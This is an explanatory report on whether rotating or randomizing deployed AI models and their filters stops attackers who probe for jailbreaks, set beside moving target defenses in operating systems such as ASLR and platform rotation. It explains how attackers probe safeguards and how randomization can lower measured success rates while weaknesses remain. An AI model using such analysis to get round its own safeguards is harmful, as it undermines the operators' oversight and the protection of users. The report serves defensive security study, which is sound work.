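# Does rotating or randomizing deployed AI models stop attackers who probe them?

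## What rotating and randomizing a deployed model mean

Companies that offer AI models to the public add safeguards, and some users try to get past them by probing, which means sending a system many inputs to learn where its defenses fail. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. If the system never changes, an attacker has unlimited time to find one, so some security researchers propose that operators keep changing it. Operators can do this through rotation, which replaces the model, filter or platform with another over time, or randomization, which lets chance decide part of how the system handles each request. The question is whether either method stops an attacker who keeps probing, and what would count as stopping one.

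### The path of a request

A chatbot is a chain of parts. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defenses against them, sorts the defenses by where they act, using five places that follow the path of a request. An input filter, usually a small classifier model or a set of rules, reads the user's text and can block it. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, accompanies any text that gets through. The model then uses its weights, the numbers set by training, to predict what should come next in all this text; training on safety data makes a model inclined to refuse. Decoding turns the predictions into words, and the operator can intervene there too, for instance by cutting off a reply that has begun to go wrong. An output filter checks the reply before the user sees it.

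The large AI companies have converged on layers of this kind because training a model to refuse has not been enough by itself, according to *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026). An operator can vary each layer on one of three timescales.

| Part | Per request | Per account | Per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Chance picks one of several filters | Vetted users skip the filter | The operator retrains it |
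| System prompt | Chance picks one of several wordings | Each business customer writes its own | The operator rewrites it |
| Weights | A different model answers some requests | Some users get a different model | A new version replaces the old |
| Decoding | Chance picks each word | Customers choose their own settings | The operator changes the defaults |
| Output filter | Chance picks one of several filters | Risky accounts get a stricter filter | The operator retrains it |

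Commercial systems already do some of this by varying the model or its safeguards between requests or accounts. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that watch for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. When a filter fires, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the answer, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The weights behind the reply can therefore change from one request to the next. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic restricts it to a small number of trusted partners. OpenAI has a model refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company rates as higher risk, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

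None of these arrangements is random. A rule decides who gets which treatment, and a patient attacker can learn a rule.

### Chance in every reply

Randomness enters at decoding. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each next token it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

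Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is a setting called temperature. In sampling, the system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this for the next token.

Suppose a model is answering a borderline request and only three tokens are possible for its first word: "Sorry", "That" and "Sure". At temperature 1, their probabilities are in the ratio 16 to 4 to 1. Halving the temperature squares those numbers, making the ratio 256 to 16 to 1, while doubling it takes their square roots, making the ratio 4 to 2 to 1.

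| Temperature | "Sorry" | "That" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93.8% | 5.9% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 76.2% | 19.0% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% |

The lower the temperature, the more often the model draws the likeliest token. As the temperature approaches zero, it draws that token practically every time, so the same input gets practically the same reply. Two other decoding settings, top_k and top_p, shorten the list of candidates before the draw. Top_k keeps a fixed number of the likeliest tokens, while top_p keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold. For example, at temperature 1 and a top_p threshold of 0.9, "Sorry" and "That" already cover 95.2%, so "Sure" is dropped.

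Sampling can help an attacker who repeats a refused request, but it can also make a reliable attack less reliable. Near temperature zero, a model that refuses a request once will refuse it every time. At temperature 1, the reply in the example opens with "Sure" once in 21 tries on average, so the chance of seeing it at least once in 20 tries is 1 − (20/21)^20, or about 62%. The first word does not determine the whole reply, so these figures only illustrate the arithmetic. An input that works every time near temperature zero may fail on some tries at temperature 1.

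Customers of the leading models increasingly cannot turn this randomness off, so an operator who proposes to randomize a language model is usually adding randomness to a system that already chooses each word at random. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, tells users in its *Claude Fable 5* documentation to leave the temperature at 1.0 or unset and top_p at 0.99 or above. From Claude Opus 4.7 on, the model ignores temperature, top_p and top_k, according to the *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, reproduces the error message that a customer gets for requesting any temperature other than the default of 1. However, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 accept the temperature setting when the customer switches their reasoning off, according to the software firm Vstorm.

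Providers also replace models routinely. Fable 5.1 succeeded Fable 5 within months, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the newer Claude Opus 5 alongside Opus 4.8 as a permitted fallback. The filters changed as well. Anthropic designed the safeguards on Fable 5.1 to block the same risky exchanges as before, but let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and has strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with every launch since February.

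Rotation can make an attacker's knowledge of a model useless only if the old model is withdrawn, and these releases usually leave the old version on sale. AWS gives June 9, 2027, a year after launch, as the earliest date it might retire Fable 5, so an attacker who has spent months learning that model can keep using what they learned.

### Moving target defense

The argument for changing a system before attackers have learned how it works comes from computer security, where the approach is called moving target defense. The glossary entry *moving target defense*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as controlled change across several dimensions of a system to increase attackers' uncertainty, give them less time to act and increase the resources they need for probing.

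Moving target defense is a response to the fact that ordinary systems rarely change. Okhravi, Streilein and Bauer (2016) point out in *Moving Target Techniques* that millions of machines run identical copies of popular software, so one working attack fits them all, and that attackers can take a copy of a defensive program and study it at leisure. The defender has to find and fix every flaw because the attacker needs only one. Zhuang (2015), in a dissertation on the theory of such defenses, identifies time as the attacker's advantage. Okhravi, Hobson and colleagues (2014) list five stages of an attack: finding the target, collecting details about it, developing an attack, launching it and keeping a foothold. Development can happen offline, without contact with the target. If the system changes during that stage, the attacker launches the attack against a system that differs from the one they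 studied. The best-known example in use is address space randomization, in which operating systems place a program's contents at unpredictable positions in memory.

*A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2019) describes every such defense in terms of three choices: a set of configurations C to switch between, a timing function T that determines when to switch, and a movement rule M that selects the next configuration based on the history of past ones. For a language model, C might be four model versions or ten wordings of a system prompt. The survey's one firm requirement is that M involve chance. If an operator runs models 1, 2 and 3 in a fixed order, an attacker who can beat only model 2 can work out the order and wait for that model.

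If an attacker needs five days to learn a system and build a working attack, the attack will work for twenty-five days when the operator changes the system every thirty days, but will be obsolete before it is ready when the operator changes it every three. This holds only if the attacker has to start over after each change. If most of what worked on the old version works on the new one, the attacker needs only an afternoon to adapt, and the schedule hardly matters. The attacker must also need days to learn the system, and one with an automated search may need far less time.

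Randomizing each request works by a different mechanism, although the literature uses the same name for it. It makes an attack less reliable, but what the attacker has learned stays valid. If each request goes to A, B or C with equal probability, an attack that beats only B keeps working on one request in three for as long as the three models are in service. The benefit of both rotation and randomization depends on diversity, the degree to which the variants have different weaknesses. Choosing at random among three models that share a flaw gives no protection against attacks that exploit it.

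*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input* (2026) extends the same case for movement to language models. It cites two public competitions in which attackers systematically got around fixed filters, and concludes that the next generation of defenses must reconfigure themselves when a new kind of attack appears. It concedes that this takes a lot of computing power.

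### Kerckhoffs's principle

By contrast, an older rule of security design is that a system must not depend on secrecy. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs made this the second of his six requirements for military ciphers, adding that the system must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, in which security should rest on the choice of key alone and the designer should treat everything else as public. Relying instead on the attacker's ignorance of the design is called security through obscurity.

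A moving target defense satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle if the operator could publish the whole scheme (the pool of models, the schedule and the odds) without weakening the defense, because the only secret is the current random draw, which serves as the key. It violates the principle if the protection depends on attackers not knowing that the operator rotates models, or which models are in the pool. Kerckhoffs's third requirement, that keys be easy to change, reads like an argument for rotation. Petitcolas generalizes it to say that a system should have few secrets and that they should be easy to replace.

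These random draws are very small compared with cryptographic keys, though. Okhravi, Hobson and colleagues note that randomization is only as effective as the uncertainty it creates, which they measure as entropy. Entropy grows with the number of possible values and with how evenly probability is spread over them. A choice among four equally likely filters has two bits of entropy, so a guess is right one time in four. A modern cipher key commonly has 128 bits or more. The filters are also weaker than their entropy suggests, because a wrong key decrypts nothing, but a single input may get past all four filters, in which case the attacker doesn't need to know which one is in use.

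### What the attacker knows and what tests count

Security researchers classify attackers by how much of a model they can see. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Xu and colleagues assume that such an attacker can watch for refusals, revise the input in response and practice on a substitute model. White-box access also exposes the model's internals, including its weights. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) calls black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the interface that every customer has. It says white-box attacks are still worth studying because they show how a system holds up in the worst case.

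An adaptive attacker knows the defense and adjusts to it. Testing against such an attacker applies Kerckhoffs's assumption. It matters more for changing defenses than for most others, because an attack built for a fixed system will often fail against a changing one, and that failure doesn't show that the changing system is safe. Transfer means that an attack found on one model also works on another. Rotation depends on low transfer between the models.

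The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that succeed. A human or automated judge decides which attempts count as successes. Xu and colleagues define the judge as a function that returns true if the model's reply fulfills the attacker's original harmful request. They also criticize the field for relying on this one number, which leaves out whether an attack works again on a second run and whether it transfers. Those omissions are serious when the defense being tested randomizes or rotates models.

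### Three meanings of defeat

The question for each case that follows, from operating systems to language models, is whether the change stopped the attacker from ever succeeding, made success take more effort, or only kept the weakness from showing up in tests.

Cryptographers can sometimes prove that an attacker will never succeed under stated conditions. NIST points out that widely used machine learning algorithms have no information-theoretic proofs of security, and that developers adopt most protections because they appear to work. Changing the model does not provide such a proof. If every variant has some weakness, a system that switches between them always has one too, and the operator is relying on attackers not finding it in time.

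Making attacks harder is a more modest aim, and Anthropic states it for its own filters. Anthropic thinks it is likely impossible to rule out every universal jailbreak, meaning one that lets a user treat the model as if the safeguards were absent. It wants the remaining ones to be "slow and costly" enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. How much a given increase in difficulty helps depends on the rest of the system. If an attack gets past one filter in three and the system picks the filter at random, the attacker needs three tries on average instead of one. An automated search can easily make the extra tries, but an attacker may have to stop if the operator closes the account after two suspicious requests.

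A defense can also lower the measured success rate of attacks without fixing the weakness they exploit. Suppose a tester sends 100 attack inputs once each, and 60 succeed. The operator then adds randomness, the tester sends the same inputs again, and 20 succeed. The change may have stopped 40 of them, leaving 20 that still work every time. Or all 100 may now work on one try in five, in which case an attacker who sends each input ten times will get about 89 through, more than before the change. The tester can tell these cases apart by sending each input repeatedly. Another way is to compare the defense with its deterministic counterpart, which is the same defense with its random choices fixed once so that the same input always gets the same result. If adaptive attackers easily break the fixed version, and also break the random version once they allow for the randomness, then the randomness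 lowered the measured rate without removing the weakness.

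## Address space randomization in operating systems

Address space layout randomization (ASLR), which randomizes where a program's parts sit in memory, is the most successful and widely deployed defense based on diversity, according to Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011) in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*. Attackers and researchers have worked on it for more than twenty years. They have measured how much effort an attacker needs to overcome a random secret, and worked out mathematically when changing the secret more often helps.

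### What ASLR hides

A running program keeps its code, data and shared libraries at numbered positions in memory called addresses. Programs in older languages such as C often don't check that incoming data fits the space reserved for it, and the excess can overwrite neighboring memory, including the records that determine which instruction runs next. An attacker can use this kind of flaw, called a memory-corruption vulnerability, to redirect the program, but usually has to know the address to send it to. Such flaws still make up more than 20% of reported vulnerabilities, according to *The Illusion of Randomness* (2024), a study of how well current operating systems randomize addresses.

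Without randomization, attackers can read memory addresses off their own copy of the program. These addresses became more important to attackers once operating systems began to mark each part of memory as either writable or executable, but never both. Attackers could then no longer run code they had sent in. They had to use code already in memory, so they needed to know where it was.

PaX, a project that produces security patches for Linux, designed address space layout randomization (ASLR) to keep attackers from knowing where things are in a program's memory. Its software adds a separate random offset to each of three areas: the program's own code and data, the libraries, and the stack, which holds temporary data. On 32-bit Intel processors, these offsets have 16, 16 and 24 bits of randomness respectively, so a library can be in any of 65,536 positions. PaX wanted attacks to fail with a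 calculable probability and to be noticed, since a wrong guess will most likely crash the program.

Evans and colleagues date the first version of address space layout randomization (ASLR) to 2000, and a developer posting as PaXTeam (2015) wrote that the design had not changed since 2001. OpenBSD turned on a version by default in 2003. Linux included a partial version in 2005, and Windows followed with Vista in 2007. Apple added a limited version to Mac OS X 10.5 and later brought ASLR to the iPhone.

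PaX published the design of ASLR, and only the current layout is secret, so ASLR satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle. Its protection depends on there being enough possible layouts and on attackers not learning which one is in use.

### Too few positions, gaps and leaks

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, showed that 65,536 possible positions were too few to stop an attacker from guessing the right one. They ran an Apache web server on 32-bit Linux with PaX, gave it a flaw similar to one in a real Oracle product, and had a program guess where the standard library was. Over ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average, ranging from 29 to 810. When a wrong guess crashed one of the server's processes, the server started another with the same layout, so each failure permanently ruled out one position. Shacham and colleagues concluded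 that the only benefit of such randomization on 32-bit machines was to slow the spread of worms a little. Without major changes to how those machines manage memory, at most 20 bits could be randomized, giving about a million positions. That would have made the attack sixteen times longer, or about an hour on average.

Brad Spengler, the developer of the security package grsecurity, called this a straw man in an email that Eren (2004) quoted on a security mailing list. The researchers had attacked over a local network, where connections are about a hundred times faster than over the internet, and their server accepted 150 connections at once. Because of a peculiarity of Apache, they also didn't have to guess another 24 bits. More broadly, Spengler objected that thousands of crashes are conspicuous. A monitoring program would need fewer than five to recognize the attack, and the record of a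 crash would let the administrator find the flaw, so the attacker could no longer use it.

Shacham and colleagues had considered monitoring and thought it impractical. If the monitor shuts the server down, anyone who can crash it can take the site offline, and they cited a report that downtime cost Amazon about $180,000 an hour. Blocking the source of the requests fails if the attacker controls thousands of hijacked computers. Spengler replied that 100,000 stolen credit card numbers would cost Amazon more than an hour offline would. The protection from 16 bits of randomization depends heavily on whether operators can respond to an attack. About one attack in 13,000 succeeds if the operator stops each one after five wrong guesses, but practically all succeed if nobody reacts.

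Attackers could also avoid guessing by using whatever the system had not randomized. Evans and colleagues report that Apple's Snow Leopard randomized libraries but not the stack, the heap (where a program keeps most of its data) or the program's own code. Windows 7 and Ubuntu randomized a program's code only if its developer had asked for it.

Basic ASLR is also vulnerable to leaks. It moves a whole library by a single offset, so one leaked address reveals where everything else in the library is. Researchers responded with finer randomization that also shuffles the library's contents. *Moving Targets vs. Moving Adversaries* (Sadeghi, 2017) describes the ideal result, in which an attacker has to build a separate exploit for every user. It also reports that a single leaked code address has been enough to defeat even fine-grained schemes, because an attacker can use it to find the rest while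 the program runs.

The remaining option is to reshuffle the program as it runs. PaX had ruled this out because a running program no longer has all the information needed to move its parts, but later tools managed it. In *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP* (2019), Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues measured how often a defender would have to reshuffle. They assumed that the attacker already had one leaked address, and timed how long it took to find enough usable code in programs that included browsers and web servers. To stay ahead, the defender would have to reshuffle at least every 1.5 to 3.5 seconds, depending on the program. Starting from a different leaked address changed how long the search took, but not what the attacker could eventually find.

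### Five kinds of attack on a changing secret

Evans and colleagues studied when, in general, it helps to replace the secret while the system is running. In their model, a defender runs a service S with a flaw that the attacker knows about and the defender does not. The defender draws a secret key k at random and runs a transformed version of the service, T_k(S), which responds to legitimate inputs just as S does but on which an attack written for S fails. For ASLR, the key is the memory layout. An attacker who learns k can build a version of the attack that works, but needs time to probe the service and to build and launch the attack. If the defender switches to a new key before the attack finishes, the attack fails.

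Whether switching keys helps depends on how the attacker gets past the key, and Evans and colleagues distinguish five classes of attack.

| Class | What the attacker does | Benefit of changing the key |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | Uses a flaw that the key does not affect | None |
| Deputy | Gets the program to apply the key to the attack | None |
| Brute force and entropy reduction | Guesses, or builds an attack that works for many keys at once | At most doubles the expected time |
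| Probing | Sends requests that reveal the key, then attacks | Some, at a very high rate of change |
| Incremental | Learns the key piece by piece over many probes | Possibly large |

Shuffling a web server's memory does not stop an attacker who exploits a mistake in how the site handles database queries. This is circumvention, as is any attack that uses only the regions a system leaves unrandomized. In a deputy attack, the attacker uses the program's own code for applying the key, without learning the key. Changing the key, however often, would not affect either kind of attack.

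To stop a probing attack, the defender has to change the key after the probe that reveals it and before the attack that uses it. Evans and colleagues point out that software can build the attack automatically, so the defender has only the time of two network round trips to change the key. Changing keys that fast takes too many resources for most services. The limit of 1.5 to 3.5 seconds that Ahmed and colleagues found is longer because fine-grained shuffling forces the attacker to keep searching after the first leak.

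### Why constant change only doubles the guessing

Shacham and colleagues derived the factor of two for brute force. Let N be the number of equally likely keys. If the key stays fixed, the attacker crosses off each wrong guess and never repeats it. The right key is equally likely to come first, second or last in the attacker's list, so the average number of guesses is

(1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2, or about N/2.

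If the key changes after every guess, an attacker gains nothing by ruling out old guesses. With N possible keys, each guess succeeds with probability 1/N, so the attack takes N guesses on average. Changing the key several times between guesses doesn't raise that average, so N is the most any schedule can achieve. For the Apache server, the average would rise from about 32,768 guesses (216 seconds) to 65,536 (about seven minutes). Adding one bit of randomness to a fixed key would also double the average, which is why Shacham and colleagues recommended adding randomness over changing the key more often.

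PaX gives the chance of success within x guesses, with N possible keys, as x/N for a fixed key and 1 − (1 − 1/N)^x for one that changes after every guess. After N/2 guesses the chances are 50% and 39%, and after N guesses they are 100% and 63%. The two formulas give practically the same result for the first few guesses, so changing the key adds almost nothing if a monitor stops the attacker after five crashes.

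An experiment in *The Illusion of Randomness* fits this calculation. Linux draws a new layout each time a program starts, so the formula for a changing key applies. The attacked library had 19 bits of randomness, or 524,288 possible positions, and the formula predicts that many tries on average. Over 500 runs, the attack needed an average of 555,765, about 6% more.

### A key learned one byte at a time

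Changing the key can help most against incremental attacks, because the attacker loses partial progress with every change. Evans and colleagues consider a key of four bytes, each with 256 possible values. An attacker who has to guess all four at once faces about 4.3 billion combinations. If the system's reactions reveal when a single byte is right, the attacker can solve the bytes one at a time, with at most 256 probes each. Finding a fixed key then takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 probes, and 514 on average.

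Now suppose the defender draws a new key after every m probes, so that the attacker has to find all four bytes within m probes or start over. If the attacker tries the values of each byte in a fixed order, every possible key corresponds to one pattern of failures and successes. A key falls within m probes if its four successes fit among them. For m up to 259, the number of such keys is the number of ways to choose four positions out of m, so the chance of success per period is

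P(m) = C(m, 4)/256^4.

For m = 100 this is 3,921,225 divided by 4,294,967,296, or 0.091%.

The denominator is the number of equally likely keys. With b pieces of s possible values each, that number is s^b. The formula that Evans and colleagues print has 2^(sb) instead, which is correct only if s stands for the eight bits in a byte and not, as in their definition, for its 256 values. With the correct denominator, the model gives these results:

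| Key changes every | Chance of success per key | Chance within 1,024 probes | Average probes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 100% | 514 |
| 500 probes | 46% | 71% | 960 |
| 200 probes | 1.5% | 7.3% | 13,000 |
| 100 probes | 0.091% | 0.91% | 110,000 |
| 50 probes | 0.0054% | 0.11% | 930,000 |
| 25 probes | 0.00029% | 0.012% | 8.5 million |
| 4 probes | 0.00000002% | 0.000006% | 17 billion |

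Changing the key every 500 probes gains the defender less than a factor of two, while changing it every 100 gains a factor of about 200. The difference is this large because an attacker has to be lucky with all four bytes in the same period, so halving a short period makes success about sixteen times less likely.

Evans and colleagues nevertheless call changing the key every 50 or 100 probes ineffective, because the attacker's chance of success soon passes 90%. With a change every 100 probes, reaching 90% takes about 252,000 probes, some 250 times as many as a fixed key can withstand. An attacker can send that many in 14 minutes at 300 probes per second, a rate that *The Illusion of Randomness* treats as realistic.

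A defender who changes keys on a fixed schedule can't control how many probes arrive between changes. Evans and colleagues cite a system that replaced its keys every 100 milliseconds and ran 14% slower on average. At 300 probes per second, each key would face 30 probes, and the attacker would need about ten hours for a 90% chance of success. At 1,900 probes per second, each key would face 190, and the attacker would need about 19 seconds for the same chance. *The Illusion of Randomness* reports reaching the higher rate on one machine by running eight copies of the attack in parallel.

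The defender can also change the key in response to events, such as a crash or a suspicious request. The key then changes more often when the attacker is more active, but an attacker may find a probe that does not trigger the change. Evans and colleagues therefore favor combining both methods.

They also suggest stacking several randomized defenses. If the attacker has to break two at once, the numbers of possible keys multiply, so 24 bits of address randomization and a one-byte key give 32 bits in total. If the attacker can test each defense separately, the numbers only add, as with the four bytes.

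### Running several variants at once

N-variant systems don't need a secret. The operator runs two or more variants of a program side by side, sends every input to all of them and compares how they behave. They should react identically to ordinary inputs, so any difference is a sign of attack. In Evans and colleagues' simplest example, all addresses begin with 0 in one variant and with 1 in the other. An attack that must supply an exact address can be right for at most one variant. The other will crash or behave differently, and the operator can stop both.

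This makes guessing, probing and learning the key piece by piece pointless, because even an attacker who knew both layouts would have no address that is valid in both. Circumvention attacks remain possible, and so do deputy attacks, since each variant contains its own code for applying the transformation.

The drawback is that the operator has to run everything at least twice and remove every other source of variation. Programs that do several things at once may do them in a different order each time, which would set off false alarms. Two language models that each pick words at random would give different outputs on almost every request.

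Ochoa, Banescu and colleagues (2017), in *Reasoning about Probabilistic Defense Mechanisms against Remote Attacks*, treat a randomized defense as a cryptographic game in which the attacker may send a limited number of queries. The defense is effective if the attacker has only a negligible chance of finding an input that overflows the program's memory without crashing it. They calculate limits on that chance for several defenses, which gives cryptographic-style guarantees under stated conditions. Leaks can break those conditions, but Ochoa and colleagues argue that running replicas can close some leaks and make attacks harder even after the keys have leaked.

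### What ASLR costs attackers today

Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit computers to solve the problem of guessing, because they thought at least 40 bits would be available for randomization. At 300 guesses per second, an attacker would need more than a century to try every 40-bit value, and would almost certainly be noticed.

Twenty years later, 64-bit machines had arrived, but their operating systems still lacked most of the expected randomness. *The Illusion of Randomness* recorded the positions of objects in memory over millions of program runs and thousands of restarts. It put the practical maximum at 35 bits of randomness on Intel processors and 33 on Apple's. None of the systems reached that maximum for the parts of memory that attackers most want to find.

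| System | Program's own code | Libraries | New layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 5.17 | 28.9 bits | 28.8 bits | At each program start |
| Linux 6.4 | 28.8 bits | 19.0 bits if larger than 2 MB | At each program start |
| Windows 11 | 17.0 bits | 19.0 bits | At each restart of the computer |
| macOS 13.4 on Apple processors | 11.6 bits | 15.6 bits | Libraries only at each restart |

At 300 tries per second, guessing 28.8 random bits that change with every try takes about 19 days on average, and guessing 19 takes about half an hour. In the experiment with the 19-bit library, the attack took just under 33 minutes on average, and about four minutes with eight copies running at once. The researchers want 31 bits, which would take 83 days to guess. The drop on Linux was a side effect of a change in version 5.18 that sped up memory by handling it in larger blocks, which left fewer possible starting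 addresses for a large library. Ubuntu has raised its randomization setting in response.

ASLR has therefore slowed attacks, by minutes on some systems and by weeks on others, which gives monitoring a chance to detect them. It also turns many attempted takeovers into crashes, which Evans and colleagues count as a success because a crash exposes no confidential data. These results measure the effort per attack, not the number of attacks, so they cannot show that ASLR has made attacks rarer. They also apply only to attackers who have to guess addresses. On Linux, a leaked heap address reduces the search for the program's code by a factor of about 32,000, according to *The Illusion of Randomness*.

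### Kernel randomization and memory tagging

Since 2014, Linux has also been able to randomize the position of its kernel, the core of the operating system. Project Zero (2025), Google's vulnerability research team, reported in *Defeating KASLR by Doing Nothing at All* that Linux no longer randomizes one part of kernel memory on 64-bit Arm processors.

Developers disagreed about whether to restore the randomness. In the mailing-list thread *[RFC PATCH] arm64* (2026), Seth Jenkins of Google supported restoring it, although researchers had found ways to bypass kernel randomization through the hardware more than nine years earlier. Someone who replied agreed that it still makes real-world attacks harder.

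A second proposal, Biesheuvel's *[PATCH 0/4] arm64* (2026), left the region at its predictable location but removed the writable copy of the kernel's data from it. An attacker who knows the location can no longer use it to change the data, and the defense does not depend on a secret that could be guessed or leaked. A mailing-list message of June 2026 lists the change among those added to the Arm branch of the Linux code.

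Memory tagging goes further by checking each use of protected memory. The system gives every block of memory a secret tag, and the processor allows only requests that carry the same tag. A mismatch crashes the program at once. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* (2025) describes a version that is always on in the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air and covers the kernel and more than 70 other processes. This version combines tags with memory management that separates different types of data. Google had offered tagging on Android a year earlier, but only to users who opted in.

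Apple's evidence comes from its own attack team, which worked on the design from 2020 to 2025. The team took real attacks that spyware makers had used against iPhones, each a chain of several flaws. It tried to rebuild them for the new system as an adaptive attacker would, replacing flaws that no longer worked with new ones, but could not restore any of the chains. The team also examined the recent flaws it thought most likely to survive, and found that the few remaining effects were too unreliable to build an attack on. Apple still says that perfect security does not exist, and describes its aim as making such attacks far more expensive.

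The tags are random, and Apple frequently reseeds the random number generator so that attackers cannot predict the next ones. Tags already in use can still leak, as addresses can. Researchers showed that attackers could learn the tags on Google's Pixel phones from traces the processor leaves when it works ahead on instructions it may not need. Apple says it designed its processors so that tag values cannot influence how they work ahead.

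## Moving a server between operating systems

Address space layout randomization moves a program's parts around in memory, but a defender can also replace the operating system while the program keeps running. Carter, Okhravi and Riordan tested this at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defense research center, in *Quantitative Analysis of Active Cyber Defenses Based on Temporal Platform Diversity* (2014). Replacing the operating system is the closest parallel in ordinary software to rotating AI models, because users keep the same service while the defender swaps what runs underneath it, and each replacement has its own flaws.

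### Five operating systems and two exploits

The laboratory used its own software, Talent, which pauses an application, saves its state and resumes it on a machine with a different operating system. The five operating systems were four versions of Linux (Fedora, Gentoo, Debian and CentOS) and FreeBSD, which is based on Unix and shares little code with them. After 20 to 30 seconds on one system, the application moved to another, chosen at random.

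Carter and colleagues attacked the system with two real exploits (working attacks on particular flaws). One worked only on Gentoo, the other worked on both Fedora and CentOS, and neither worked on Debian or FreeBSD. The exploits became available at random moments and hit every platform in the pool at once. From then on, the attacker had control whenever the application was on a vulnerable platform. They tested rotations of one to five platforms, with 300 runs of 15 minutes for each, and measured how much of the time the attacker held control for longer than a target period.

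### Brief control and lasting control

Adding platforms made the system less secure against an attacker who needed control only briefly, because one vulnerable platform in the rotation was enough. Rotation helped only when the attacker needed uninterrupted control for much longer than the application stayed on one platform, because the attack then succeeded only if the application ran on several vulnerable platforms in a row.

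Okhravi, Riordan and Carter (2014), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Dynamic Platform Techniques as a Defensive Mechanism*, found that when a server stayed on each platform for 40 to 60 seconds, adding platforms helped an attacker who needed between 60 and 120 seconds of control but hindered one who needed more than 120. The researchers found the results so unexpected that they first suspected a mistake in their data.

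Simple counting produces the same pattern. Suppose three of the five platforms are vulnerable and the defender, not knowing which, picks some of them blindly and gives each an equal share of the time. The attacker's chance of success depends on the goal:

| Platforms in use | Control at any moment | Control for more than half the time | Control through a full cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
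| 2 | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 100% | 70% | 10% |
| 4 | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Carter and colleagues compare the middle case to gerrymandering. A defender who uses all five platforms is certain to lose, because the server is vulnerable three-fifths of the time, which is more than half. A defender who picks two platforms at random loses only if both are vulnerable.

A random schedule has a further weakness. If an attacker needs several vulnerable platforms in a row and wins permanently once it gets them, a random schedule will eventually produce that run, just as repeated coin flips will eventually produce ten heads in a row. Rotation delays the attacker very little when the required run is short, but the delay grows quickly with the length of the run. With three vulnerable platforms out of five, the formula that Carter and colleagues derive gives an average wait of about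 12 stays for a run of three, 105 for six and 1,700 for ten. At 25 seconds per stay, that is about 5 minutes, 44 minutes and 12 hours.

### Diversity without randomness

Carter and colleagues next asked which platform the defender should choose at each move. They compared the platforms' source code using a tool that scores identical code 1 and completely different code 0. The four Linux systems scored between 0.59 and 0.87 with one another, while FreeBSD scored between 0.03 and 0.04 with each of them.

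They then simulated 500 trials of 100 periods each. In each trial they made one platform vulnerable and gave every other platform a chance of having the same flaw equal to its similarity score. The attacker needed three vulnerable periods in a row to succeed. The attacker succeeded in 2% of trials when the defender always moved to the platform least similar to the recent ones, and in 79% when the defender chose uniformly at random.

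The least-similar rule soon settles into a fixed cycle of Fedora, Debian and FreeBSD. An attacker can predict every move but gains nothing from it unless all three platforms have the flaw, which has a 1.6% chance based on the similarity scores. Random choice does badly because the flaw starts on a Linux system in four trials out of five, and it then has a 98% chance of affecting at least one other platform. Two vulnerable platforms are enough for the attacker, since a random schedule can alternate between them.

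Diversity, which determines whether the attack will work on the next platform, is therefore separate from randomness, which determines whether the attacker can predict that platform. Based on the similarity scores, the attacker would succeed about 16% of the time against a fixed cycle of three platforms chosen without regard to similarity. The rate falls to about 2% if the cycle includes FreeBSD and rises to between 36% and 39% if all three platforms are Linux systems. By this estimate, most of the improvement over 79% came from giving up random moves, and the rest from making sure that FreeBSD was in the cycle.

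This advantage disappears if the attacker needs only one vulnerable period. The application spent 49% of its time on vulnerable platforms under the least-similar rule and 54% under random choice, so either schedule would soon have exposed it.

Code similarity is also a rough guide to shared flaws, as Carter and colleagues acknowledge. Neither of their two exploits worked on both Fedora and Gentoo, the most similar pair, with a score of 0.87. One did work on both Fedora and CentOS, which scored only 0.66.

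### An attacker who learns the schedule

In *Increasing Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based Defense* (2013), Colbaugh, Glass and Zage of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, had reached the opposite conclusion about randomness. Their theorem concerns a defender who switches between several filters for spam or malware. If the attacker adapts well, or if the filters are equally good, the defender's best strategy is to switch uniformly at random.

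Carter and colleagues attribute the difference to what the attacker has at the start. The Sandia attacker begins with nothing and learns by watching the defense, so a predictable defense helps it. The Lincoln attacker already has every exploit that will ever be available and has nothing to learn from the schedule. Unlike the Lincoln attacker, the Sandia attacker also doesn't need to keep control over several periods.

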